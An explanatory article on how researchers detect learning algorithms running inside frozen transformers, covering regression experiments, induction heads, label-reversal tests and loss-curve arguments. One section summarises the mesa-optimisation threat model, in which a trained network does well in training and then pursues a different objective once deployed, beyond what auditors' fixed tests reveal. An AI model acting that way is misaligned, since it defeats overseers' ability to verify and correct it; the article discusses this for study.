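# Detecting learning algorithms inside trained neural networks

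## What does it mean for a trained network to run a learning algorithm?

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then ordinarily stay fixed when the network is used. A network with fixed weights can still get better at a task if its input contains examples of that task. This is called in-context learning. Some networks appear to do this by running a learning algorithm of their own, which fits a small model to the examples in the input and uses that model to make predictions. Researchers have developed several ways to detect such an algorithm and identify the rule it follows. These methods draw on statistics, interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) and meta-learning (the older study of systems that learn how to learn).

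Linear regression is the standard case. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, only on sequences of numbers. For each sequence, a program drew a hidden weight vector w of 20 random numbers and random inputs x of the same size, then computed y = w·x (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up). The network received x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and had to predict each y from the pairs before it. They then froze the network and tested it on new vectors w. They measured squared error divided by 20, so that always answering zero would score 1 on average. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40. Twenty pairs without noise are just enough to determine w, so the best possible method reaches zero error at that point.

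Memorized weight vectors do not explain this result. The network was trained on 32 million of them, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best match among these would give an error of around 0.2 on a new task. When they trained on only 10,000 vectors, the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, but the network still did roughly as well as before.

Learning takes place at two levels. *Outer training* is the ordinary process that sets the network's weights. An *inner learner* is a process inside the frozen network that estimates something from the input data and uses the estimate to predict or act. In the regression case, outer training penalised only errors in y, so if the network estimates w at all, it does so because the estimate helps to predict y.

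### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word; in the regression case, each x and each y is a token. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 in the network of Garg and colleagues). Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. The numbers the network computes during a run are its *activations*, which change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

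Each layer updates the residual stream through two components, attention and a multi-layer perceptron. Attention carries information between positions. The layer computes a query qᵢ from the residual stream at position i, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from the stream at each position j up to and including i. It then forms the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the weights aᵢⱼ sum to one and are proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ), so a position whose key matches the query well gets a large weight. The layer applies a linear map to this average and adds the result to the stream at position i. The multi-layer perceptron is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a linear readout turns the residual stream into a prediction.

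Each position in these networks attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a single run gives a prediction after one example, after two, and so on. An experimenter can therefore track how the predictions improve along the sequence. The experimenter can also read the residual stream at any layer and position, or overwrite it and see how the output changes.

### The candidate algorithms

To identify which rule an inner learner follows, researchers compare it with *candidate algorithms*, known learning rules whose answers they can calculate. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs so far, and y the list of targets.

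Least squares picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². With enough examples, the solution is w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the shortest.

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖² on the squared length of w. Its solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. A larger λ shrinks the estimate further towards zero, and as λ approaches zero, the estimate approaches the least-squares solution.

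Gradient descent starts from a guess and moves it a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For squared error, one step is w′ = w − 2αXᵀ(Xw − y), where α is the learning rate. A single step from w = 0 gives 2αXᵀy. The prediction for a new x is then 2αΣyᵢ(xᵢ·x), a sum of the old targets, each weighted in proportion to the dot product of its input with x. A simplified attention layer can compute this sum.

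Bayesian updating starts from a prior p(w), a probability distribution over the possible weight vectors. It reweights the prior by how probable each w makes the data D, which gives the posterior p(w | D). Averaging the predictions of all w, weighted by the posterior, gives the posterior predictive distribution, p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw. The mean of this distribution is the single guess that minimizes expected squared error.

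A one-dimensional example shows the differences. The data are two points, (x, y) = (1, 2) and (2, 5), and the task is to predict y at x = 3.

| Rule | Estimate of w | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 12/5 = 2.4 | 7.2 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 12/6 = 2 | 6 |
| One gradient step from zero, α = 0.05 | 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Bayesian updating, normal prior and noise, both of variance 1 | posterior mean 2 | normal distribution, mean 6, variance 2.5 |

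Ridge regression and Bayesian updating give the same best guess for w when the entries of w come from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and each y carries Gaussian noise of variance σ². Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is then Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/2σ² + ‖w‖²/2τ². Multiplying by 2σ² gives the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ², so the ridge solution is the peak of the posterior, which is also its mean because the posterior is Gaussian. The penalty therefore reflects how noisy the data are relative to how large the weights tend to be. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, rely on this identity when they compare transformers with ridge regression at different noise levels.

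The answer depends on the prior, however. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences whose weight vectors came from a finite list instead of being drawn fresh each time. For that list, the Bayesian best guess uses an average of the stored vectors, each weighted by exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the vector's total squared error on the examples so far. A claim that a network is Bayesian is therefore incomplete unless it names the prior, because the same rule of inference produces ridge regression when the vectors are drawn fresh and something close to a lookup when they come from a finite list.

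### Same function, same quantities, same steps

Evidence that a network "runs" ridge regression may support stronger or weaker claims. The weakest is that the network computes the same function, meaning that it gives the same predictions as ridge regression when given the same data. Even this takes many data sets to establish, because different rules can agree on one data set. In the example above, raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the single gradient step give 2.4, exactly the least-squares answer. But if the second data point is changed to x = 3, y = 5, the gradient step gives 3.4 and least squares gives 1.7.

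Even if a network's predictions matched those of ridge regression on every data set, this would not show which method the network used. One can obtain the ridge solution by inverting a matrix once, by updating an inverse matrix after each example, or by taking many small gradient steps on the ridge objective. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with suitable weights can carry out one step of the inverse-matrix update or one step of gradient descent. The gradient step needs a hidden vector whose size grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, while their construction for the matrix update needs one that grows with d². These proofs establish what a transformer could do, but experiments are needed to find out what outer training produces.

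A stronger claim is that the network computes the same intermediate quantities as the algorithm. For the regression rules, the obvious ones are Xᵀy and the *implicit weight estimate*, the parameters of the small model that the inner learner would be fitting. Akyürek and colleagues draw the same distinction in terms from the vision scientist David Marr, placing their comparison of predictions at the "computational" level and their search for intermediate quantities at the "algorithmic" level.

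The network may not hold the quantity in its textbook form. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) recalls from linear systems theory that two minimal systems of equal dimension have the same input–output behaviour exactly when a change of coordinates turns one into the other. A weight estimate in rotated coordinates would work just as well in the network, so an experimenter has to look for it through a fitted translation. The ridge solution w also equals Xᵀc with c = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, so a network could hold one coefficient per example, spread over the sequence, and never assemble w in any one place.

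The strongest claim is that the network's parts carry out the same steps as the algorithm, in the same order. Supporting this claim requires identifying the parts and showing that interfering with one of them changes the output in the way the algorithm requires. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, use a test that is slightly weaker than this but stricter than matching isolated quantities. The test uses the computer science notion of simulation. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation between their states holds throughout the run, so that each translated state leads to the next translated state on the same input, and the outputs agree. The test compares successive states but does not examine the wiring that produces them.

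Cognitive scientists have had a similar debate about minds and programs. Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems strongly equivalent if they compute the same function by the same algorithm on the same functional architecture, and weakly equivalent if they only compute the same function. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that strong equivalence is too strict a standard for transformers and weak equivalence too lenient, and proposes a standard in between. Most evidence about inner learners also falls between the two, because it shows more than matching outputs but doesn't fully account for the steps.

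### A working criterion

A workable criterion is that a trained network contains an inner learner if it has some internal state that depends on the data in the input, changes as more data arrive, represents a task that outer training did not fix in advance, and drives the output. Some networks adapt to their input without containing an inner learner.

Suppose, for example, that a program picks a new coin for each sequence, with any chance of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely, and a network has to predict the tosses. After h heads and t tails, the best estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2). The two counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to prediction. A network meets the criterion if its activations encode the counts, update them with each toss and produce the prediction from them. Mikulik and colleagues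 describe such a network as a state machine. Its frozen weights define one rule that computes the new state from the old state and the new observation, and another that computes the output from the same two inputs. This description is literal for a recurrent network, which carries a memory vector from step to step. A transformer's state is more diffuse, since attention can use the activations at all earlier positions.

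A lookup table could give the same predictions for short sequences. Three tosses have only eight possible outcomes, so a table of eight answers would be enough. Such a table retrieves an answer without estimating anything, and it has no answer for a sequence it doesn't list.

If the program uses only two coins, with chances of heads of 0.3 and 0.7, the best predictor still keeps a state that changes with the data. That state is the odds that the coin is the 0.7 one, which are (7/3) to the power h − t. But the predictor only identifies which of two tasks it faces, and outer training has already put both into the weights. This is *task recognition*. It can look a lot like learning, because predictions improve with every toss. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) derives such improvement from training on a mixture of sources alone. But if a new coin lands heads nine times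 in ten, an estimator's prediction approaches 0.9, while the recogniser's never goes above 0.7.

Some trained networks recognize tasks they have stored, and others learn the task from the context. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on up to about 64 regression tasks predicted like the weighted average of stored vectors and did badly on new tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. When trained on few chains, the network identified the chain and retrieved its stored probabilities. When trained on many, it searched the context for earlier occurrences of the current symbol and pooled what had followed them, which also works for chains it has not seen before. For intermediate numbers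 of chains, the network at first estimated the probabilities from the context, then gradually shifted to recognizing the chain as outer training continued. A network may therefore contain an inner learner at one point in training and not at a later one.

Language models are harder to classify because no one has a list of the tasks in their training data. For these models, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define task recognition as what a model can do when it sees the examples' inputs and labels but not which label goes with which input. For example, a model can identify the task from film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" even if the labels are wrong. Task learning means acquiring a new mapping from the pairs. They concede that a model that seems to acquire a new mapping may instead be translating it back into concepts from training,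 which would be an advanced form of recognition.

Tracking a hidden state under known rules also comes close to learning. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies sources that move between hidden states. One source repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. A predictor with this rule built in must still infer the source's position in the cycle from the digits. It keeps a *belief state*, a probability distribution η over the hidden states. After each token x, it replaces η with ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of that vector's entries, where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x and moving to each next state. Shai and colleagues distinguish this updating from learning the source's structure. In their setting, the network learns the structure during outer training, and once frozen it only has to update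 its belief state.

The boundary is less sharp than the examples suggest. Formally, an unknown weight vector is a hidden state that never changes, and a recogniser with a dense enough list of tasks is hard to tell from an estimator. The third part of the criterion is what separates the two, and it is a matter of degree. Outer training builds the whole family of linear functions even into the regression network, leaving open only which member of the family the data come from.

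### Why anyone wants such a test

Much of the interest from AI safety researchers goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Outer training is an optimiser in this sense, and they argue that it may produce a network that is also an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. The network's objective may differ from the one used in training, so it could do well in training and then competently pursue a different objective afterwards.

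The argument for expecting such networks depends on the diversity of the situations they face. Suppose outer training can do a total amount P of optimisation and faces N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own response. Building a network that can do an amount x of its own optimisation uses f(x) of that total. The rest, spread evenly over the situations, adds (P − f(x))/N to each, and the network's own optimisation adds x to each. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second does not. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but the regression case is similar, because a single fitting rule works for every linear function and no list of stored answers comes close to covering them all.

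Hubinger and colleagues insist that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not on its input–output behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything. This point is important for detecting inner learners, because the same caution applies to them. An auditor's tests on a fixed set of inputs show how a network responds to those inputs, but if the network also learns in use, its later behaviour depends on data that the auditor never supplied. Hubinger and colleagues also note that deployment can differ from training in having longer running times and a larger store of past experience.

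An inner learner is not necessarily an optimiser in their sense. A network that directly computes the ridge solution does no search. A network that takes gradient steps on squared error may have squared error fixed in its wiring, with no separate objective that could be replaced. An inner learner does not need goals either. The regression network produces an estimate and a number, and nothing in it ranks outcomes in the world. An estimate can still be used to choose actions. Mikulik and colleagues also trained networks to choose between two slot machines with unknown payouts, a task for which a record of each machine's wins and losses is enough. That record shows what the network has learned about the machines but not, by itself, what the network will do with that information.

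## Does loss that falls with context length show an inner learner?

A loss that falls as the context gets longer is easier to measure than any other sign of learning, because the test needs only the network's predictions on ordinary data. On its own, it is weak evidence for an inner learner, because most data become easier to predict with more context, and any good predictor benefits from that. The test is more informative when the experimenter also alters the context, for example by attaching wrong labels to the examples in it.

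### Measuring the fall

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss at a given position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats, so p = 1/2 gives a loss of 0.69 nats and p = 1/10 gives 2.3. An experimenter plots loss against position by running the model on many documents and averaging the loss separately at each position.

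Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, condensed this curve into one number, the *in-context learning score*. It is the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means a larger improvement. Some researchers subtract the other way round and report a positive number. The choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary, and other positions led to the same conclusions. The 500th token is near the end of the 512-token contexts, and by the 50th the language and type of document are usually clear.

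The more familiar measure of in-context learning is the few-shot test, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the experimenter checks the answer to a new one. A score based on how much loss falls with context length does not depend on a choice of task, but as Olsson and colleagues concede, it does not isolate any particular behaviour. It combines the effects of everything that makes later text easier to predict.

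They tracked the score while training transformers of many sizes. At first, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gap grew abruptly to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, in the geometric mean. The gap was roughly the same for small and large models, because a larger model predicts both tokens better. Only models with a single layer never developed a large gap.

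### Copying from earlier text

During the same stretch of training, the models acquired what Olsson and colleagues call *induction heads*. A head is one of the several attention computations that a transformer layer usually runs in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mr" again. The earlier head has already written into the residual stream at "Dursley" that the preceding token was "Mr". At the second "Mr", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raises the probability of that name. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred in training.

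An induction head normally needs two layers, which would explain why one-layer models improved so little with context. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the previous position, which lets a single layer form an induction head. One-layer models then improved with context as well, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training. In small models without multi-layer perceptrons, removing the induction heads from the trained network eliminated almost all of the in-context learning. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mostly that the heads and the improvement appear together. Another mechanism that formed at the same time could therefore explain the improvement in those models.

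Copying lowers the loss as the text gets longer because there are more earlier passages to copy from. Olsson and colleagues compare it to a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which handles a new case by finding the most similar old one and repeating its answer. Such an algorithm improves with more data but fits no parameters. Copying also causes characteristic mistakes. In the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. Once the models had induction heads, they became worse at predicting "Potter" there because they predicted "Dursley" more strongly.

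Copying can also work by category. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies random sequences but also matches by category. They gave the model lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is a fruit or an animal. When the model had to supply the next number, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. A model could do well on a few-shot test this way without representing the rule that connects words to numbers.

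Copying from a single match doesn't meet the criterion for an inner learner, since nothing in the network represents the task. But copying differs only slightly from estimation. If a head attends equally to every earlier occurrence of a token, the average it computes gives the frequency of each continuation, which is an estimate. The Markov-chain network of Gibson, Cui and Reddy pools earlier occurrences in this way.

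### The same score from different causes

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) still uses the score. It compares three language models built to a common design of about 3 billion parameters. The first is an ordinary transformer, the second began with four layers and grew by duplicating some of them during training, and the third applies one block of layers twice in each run. To smooth out noise, the paper averages the loss over positions 40–60 and 490–510 in 10,000 documents. The grown and looped models both improved more with context than the ordinary one.

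The looped model nevertheless predicted worse than the ordinary model both early in the text and at the end. It scored higher because its loss started higher. Kapl and colleagues warn that the loss in either window can change the score, so they report the losses separately. They trained only one model of each kind, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

They then disabled groups of heads by replacing their outputs with average values. In all three models, disabling induction heads reduced the score most. Few-shot accuracy fell more when they disabled *function-vector heads*, which carry information about the task from the examples to the point where the model must answer. The score and few-shot accuracy therefore depend partly on different components, so a high value on one is only indirect evidence about the other.

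Two very different kinds of network can also show the same drop in the score. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the score while training a small language model and a transformer for linear regression. In the language model, it fell between steps 8,500 and 17,000, as induction heads formed. In the regression network, a similar score fell between steps 1,000 and 40,000, as the network became able to predict from the examples. Literal copying cannot explain this improvement, because the inputs were random real numbers that practically never repeat. Later in training, the regression network kept improving on typical sequences, but its in-context learning got worse for unusually large inputs, which a score computed only on typical data would not show.

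### The entropy argument

The main objection to the score would remain even if these measurement problems were solved. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers and colleagues argue that good prediction alone makes loss fall with context length, whatever the network's architecture or inner workings.

Let h_ℓ be the entropy of the token at position ℓ given all earlier tokens, which is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the source's true probabilities. No predictor can have an average loss below h_ℓ at position ℓ, and a predictor reaches h_ℓ only if its probabilities match the true ones. The loss curve therefore approaches the curve of h_ℓ as outer training succeeds.

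If the source is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same at every position, this curve can never rise. Extra information never increases average entropy, so the token at position ℓ + 1 is, on average, no harder to predict from all ℓ earlier tokens than from the latest ℓ − 1. Because the source is stationary, predicting a token from the latest ℓ − 1 tokens is exactly as hard at position ℓ + 1 as at position ℓ, so h_ℓ₊₁ ≤ h_ℓ. A hand-written program with the source's rules built in would show the same fall as a trained network.

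How fast loss falls with context length depends on the data source. For a coin with a known bias, earlier tosses carry no information about the next one, so the loss curve is flat.

The Golden Mean process produces 0s and 1s but never two 1s in a row. Suppose a 1 follows half of the 0s. A third of all tokens are then 1s, and the uncertainty about the first token is 0.64 nats. Knowing the previous token lowers it to 0.46, because a 0 always follows a 1. Tokens further back add no information, so the loss falls once and then stays level.

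Riechers and colleagues also use a variant of Markov order 5, in which a predictor needs only the last five tokens. Its curve reaches the minimum after five observations. In the Even process, the number of 1s between any two 0s must be even. A predictor that has seen only 1s cannot tell whether it is halfway through a pair, but it can once it sees a 0. The chance that no 0 has appeared yet shrinks exponentially with the length of the sequence, and the extra loss shrinks with it.

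When Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on these sources, the measured loss curves converged to the calculated ones. Once their weights were frozen, these networks only had to track a belief state.

Induction heads fit the same account. Riechers and colleagues created texts that mention either Mr Dursley or Mr Wonka, never both. The first name in the context shows which kind of text it is, and the network can then predict that name confidently. Their transformer showed the sudden change in training that Olsson and colleagues associate with induction heads, but so did a recurrent network, which has no attention heads. In this setting, the network recognizes which of two known sources the text comes from, which looks like learning a name from context.

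The argument concerns only averages over data like the training data and leaves open how a network behaves on unfamiliar sequences. It also does not show that a network lacks an inner learner, since an inner learner would lower the loss too.

An inner learner can even make the loss rise for a while on a particular source. For example, a network trained on coins with every possible bias starts by predicting heads with probability 1/2. If the coin is fair, this prediction is correct, and the expected loss is 0.69 nats. After one toss, the network gives the side that came up a probability of 2/3, and its expected loss rises to 0.75 nats. The loss returns to 0.69 nats only after many more tosses.

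### What the shape of the curve adds

One might still hope that recognition and estimation produce curves of different shapes. Suppose that a coin has a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, and the predictor knows both values. Its chance of picking the wrong coin after n tosses is the sum, over all possible sequences, of half the smaller of the two coins' probabilities for that sequence. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. Replacing one with the other gives an upper bound of ½ρⁿ, where

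ρ = √(0.2 × 0.8) + √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.8.

After 20 tosses, the probability of error, ½ × 0.8²⁰, is about 0.006. The loss above the minimum also falls exponentially and is below 0.008 nats by then.

If the bias p could be anything, the predictor has to use an estimate p̂. For small errors, this adds about (p̂ − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) nats to the expected loss per toss. The average squared error of an observed frequency after n tosses is p(1 − p)/n, so the average added loss is about 1/(2n), whatever the bias. That is 0.025 nats after 20 tosses and 0.005 after 100, by which point the chance of confusing the two known coins is about one in ten billion. On these figures, the added loss falls exponentially when the predictor is recognizing a known coin. When it is estimating the bias, the added loss follows a power law and halves each time the data doubles.

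But a long list of known sources also produces a power law. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on N coins with evenly spaced biases. With three coins, the extra loss eventually fell exponentially. As N grew, the average extra loss across the coins after n tosses approached 1/(2n), the same as for estimating an unknown bias, because neighbouring coins on a long list are hard to tell apart. With 99 coins, the biases are 0.01 apart. The typical error in the observed frequency of a fair coin is 0.5/√n, which takes 2,500 tosses to shrink to 0.01. On shorter sequences, a predictor that picks from the list behaves much like one that estimates the bias.

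Nested structure in natural text, such as brackets that must close in the right order, can also make loss fall as a power law, even when the text comes from a single source whose rules are fully known. An exponential fall therefore suggests that a network is selecting among a few clearly different alternatives, but a power law does not settle what the network is doing.

### Changing the labels

Controlled changes to the context can distinguish these possibilities better than the loss curve can. Most such experiments use few-shot classification, where the context contains labelled inputs. The table shows the results that idealised versions of three processes would produce.

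| Change to the context | Recognising a stored task | Copying from similar examples | Fitting a model to the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Little change | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy falls to chance |
| All labels reversed | Usual answers, unless the reversed task is also stored | Reversed answers | Reversed answers |
| Meaningless label words | Accuracy falls | New words used correctly | New words used correctly |
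| Examples in another order | No change | Changes if recent examples count more | No change for least squares or ridge regression |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 examples and replaced each label with a random choice from the permitted ones. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets, although the two largest ran on only six datasets. Performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, and the average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of the examples on multiple-choice tasks, but its performance on classification tasks fell by nearly 10%.

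Other changes lowered scores more. Taking the example inputs from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most cases, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. Adding examples beyond eight improved scores only slightly. These results suggest that the models mainly used the examples to identify what kind of text and which labels to expect, which is task recognition.

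These models might still be able to learn from the pairing of inputs and labels, since a predictor with a strong prior may reasonably ignore 16 noisy labels. Consistently reversed labels are a harder test because they contradict that prior instead of just adding noise.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) ran this test on two-class datasets, with 16 examples per class. They reversed the labels in the examples but not in the answer key. A model that ignores the reversal keeps its usual accuracy, while one that always gives the reversed label scores 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models dropped to about chance but not below, and smaller models in other families hardly changed. Much of the apparent conflict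 with Min and colleagues may therefore come from the choice of models.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, but small ones lost much more. On one task, deciding whether one sentence implies another, the two smaller PaLM models stayed near chance and the largest did well above it.

Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on instructions, handled meaningless labels better than PaLM did. Its smallest model beat the corresponding PaLM model by 9.6%. But Flan-PaLM was worse at following reversed labels, and none of its models fell below chance on them. So a model may fail to follow reversed labels and still be able to learn new ones, and an auditor who ran only the reversal test would underestimate the model.

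Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately in the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT model families. Recognition alone gave better-than-chance performance, but this did not improve with larger models or more examples. The ability to learn new mappings appeared as the models grew, and it improved steadily with more examples. Therefore, when labels carry no meaning, accuracy that keeps rising with more examples is better evidence of learning than accuracy at any single number of examples.

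Even so, these tests are easy to pass. A model that already distinguishes positive from negative reviews only has to work out which word goes with which class, and one clear example could be enough for that. Linear classification of made-up numerical data is harder because the boundary between the classes is new to the model. Wei and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could do this too, though copying the nearest example's label might also have beaten chance.

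Prior expectations can also persist when the context contains many examples. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compares how LLaMA and Falcon models perform with ordinary and reversed labels, at the largest number of examples tested for each task. The models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels. A method with no prior expectations about the labels, such as a classifier fitted from scratch, would do equally well on both datasets, since they differ only in that the labels are reversed.

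In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning competed during outer training, and that stronger competition correlated with worse in-context learning.

The models in these label experiments date from 2023 or earlier. The results depended heavily on model size and instruction tuning, so an auditor would have to repeat the tests on a newer model instead of relying on the published figures.

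Recent experiments on small networks control the training data as well. Kapl and colleagues trained networks on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to classify. In one version, each class of character always had the same label, so a network could read the answer from the context or memorise it. Accuracy on new characters with freshly assigned labels rose early in training, then gradually declined as memorisation improved. In another version, the labels changed with every sequence, so memorisation was useless, and all the networks reached almost 100% accuracy from context. This result rules out stored answers but not copying, since a network could find the most similar image and repeat its label.

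### Reordering the examples and changing the task

Another control is to change the order of the examples. Least squares, ridge regression and Bayesian updating for a fixed task give the same final answer in any order, but the answer from a learner that takes one gradient step per example depends on the order. With the points (1, 2) and (2, 5) from the earlier regression example, a learning rate of 0.05 and a starting weight of zero, the final weight is 1.12 in this order and 1.10 in reverse.

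Reordering the inputs can therefore help exclude candidate algorithms, but only where their order carries no information. Shuffling the tokens of a Golden Mean sequence, for example, destroys the pattern that makes it predictable. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that the order of examples often affects language models' accuracy considerably. Models whose accuracy depends on order in this way cannot be following an order-independent rule exactly.

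In their own experiment, Rød and colleagues changed the task partway through the context. They trained small transformers on linear functions of two variables, y = w·x, and on quadratic functions, which square each entry of x first. No training sequence mixed the two. At test time, the context contained up to 20 examples of one kind followed by up to 20 of the other, and the network had to predict a new value for the second function.

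With quadratic examples alone, a little more than two brought the error almost to zero. This is close to the theoretical minimum, since two examples determine two weights. Placing linear examples first raised the error, and more of them raised it further. Additional quadratic examples lowered the error, but each one lowered it less than the last. The same pattern appeared when the order of the tasks was reversed.

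The order of tasks in outer training also mattered. Networks that saw only linear functions in the first half of training and only quadratic ones in the second recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic examples. Networks trained on a random mixture throughout recovered least. The fast recovery may have little to do with adaptability, because the networks may already have been biased towards quadratic functions. They did much worse after a switch to linear examples, which Rød and colleagues interpret as forgetting of the task learned first.

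Slow recovery does not count against an inner learner. Suppose that a coin lands heads in 18 of 20 tosses, and then someone swaps it for another that lands tails in 18 of 20. An estimator that pools all 40 tosses predicts heads with probability 21/42 = 0.5, although the new coin lands heads only about one time in ten. This estimate is correct under the assumption that the coin never changes. None of the training sequences for Rød and colleagues' networks contained a change, so nothing in training would have taught the networks to allow for one. Rød and colleagues did not compare the networks' errors with those of standard regression methods on the same sequences, so it is unclear whether the interference is a flaw in the networks or what ordinary pooling of the data would produce.

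## Can a network's predictions show which algorithm it runs?

A network's predictions can rule out candidate algorithms and show which of the rest comes closest on the data tested. On their own, they don't show how the network computes its answers. Researchers give the same examples to the network and to each candidate, then measure how far apart their answers are. This comparison makes finer distinctions than changing the labels or their order, because it can separate fitting rules as similar as least squares and ridge regression.

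### Two measures of agreement

Akyürek and colleagues used two measures. The *squared prediction difference* between learners A and B is the average of

(A(D)(x′) − B(D)(x′))²

over many random data sets D and queries x′, where A(D)(x′) is A's answer to the query after seeing the data. It needs nothing but answers, so it works for any pair of learners.

The other measure compares the weights that the answers imply. The experimenter keeps the examples in the context fixed and records the network's answers to many different final queries. An ordinary least-squares fit of these answers to the queries gives the implied weights ŵ. If the network's answers were exactly linear in the query, two queries would be enough in two dimensions, because the answers to (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be the two weights. The *implied weight difference* is the average of ‖ŵ_A − ŵ_B‖² over data sets.

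For linear learners and standard normal queries, the two measures are equal, since the average of (v·x′)² is then ‖v‖². If a network's implied weights match a candidate's but its predictions do not, its predictions must include a non-linear component. Implied weights describe the network's input-output behavior, and one can compute them even if no such vector exists anywhere in its activations.

### Where the candidates disagree

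Suppose the context holds a single pair, x = (1, 1) and y = 2. Least squares gives the shortest weight vector that fits, (1, 1), and ridge regression with λ = 1 gives (2/3, 2/3). One gradient step from zero gives (4α, 4α), where α is the learning rate. For every possible query, the step makes the same prediction as least squares if α = 1/4 and the same prediction as ridge regression if α = 1/6. An experimenter who doesn't know α therefore can't distinguish the gradient step from both rules, however many queries they use.

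Now add a second pair, x = (1, 0) and y = 0.

| Rule | Weights after one pair | Weights after both | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | (0.4, 0.8) | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| One gradient step | (4α, 4α) | (4α, 4α) | 8α | 0 |

The new pair adds nothing to the gradient step because its target is zero. The step therefore gives equal weights whatever its size, while the other two rules give unequal weights. At the query (1, 1), a suitable α still makes the step's prediction match that of either rule, but at (1, −1) the three predictions differ for every α. Telling the rules apart therefore requires choosing both the examples and the queries so that the predictions differ.

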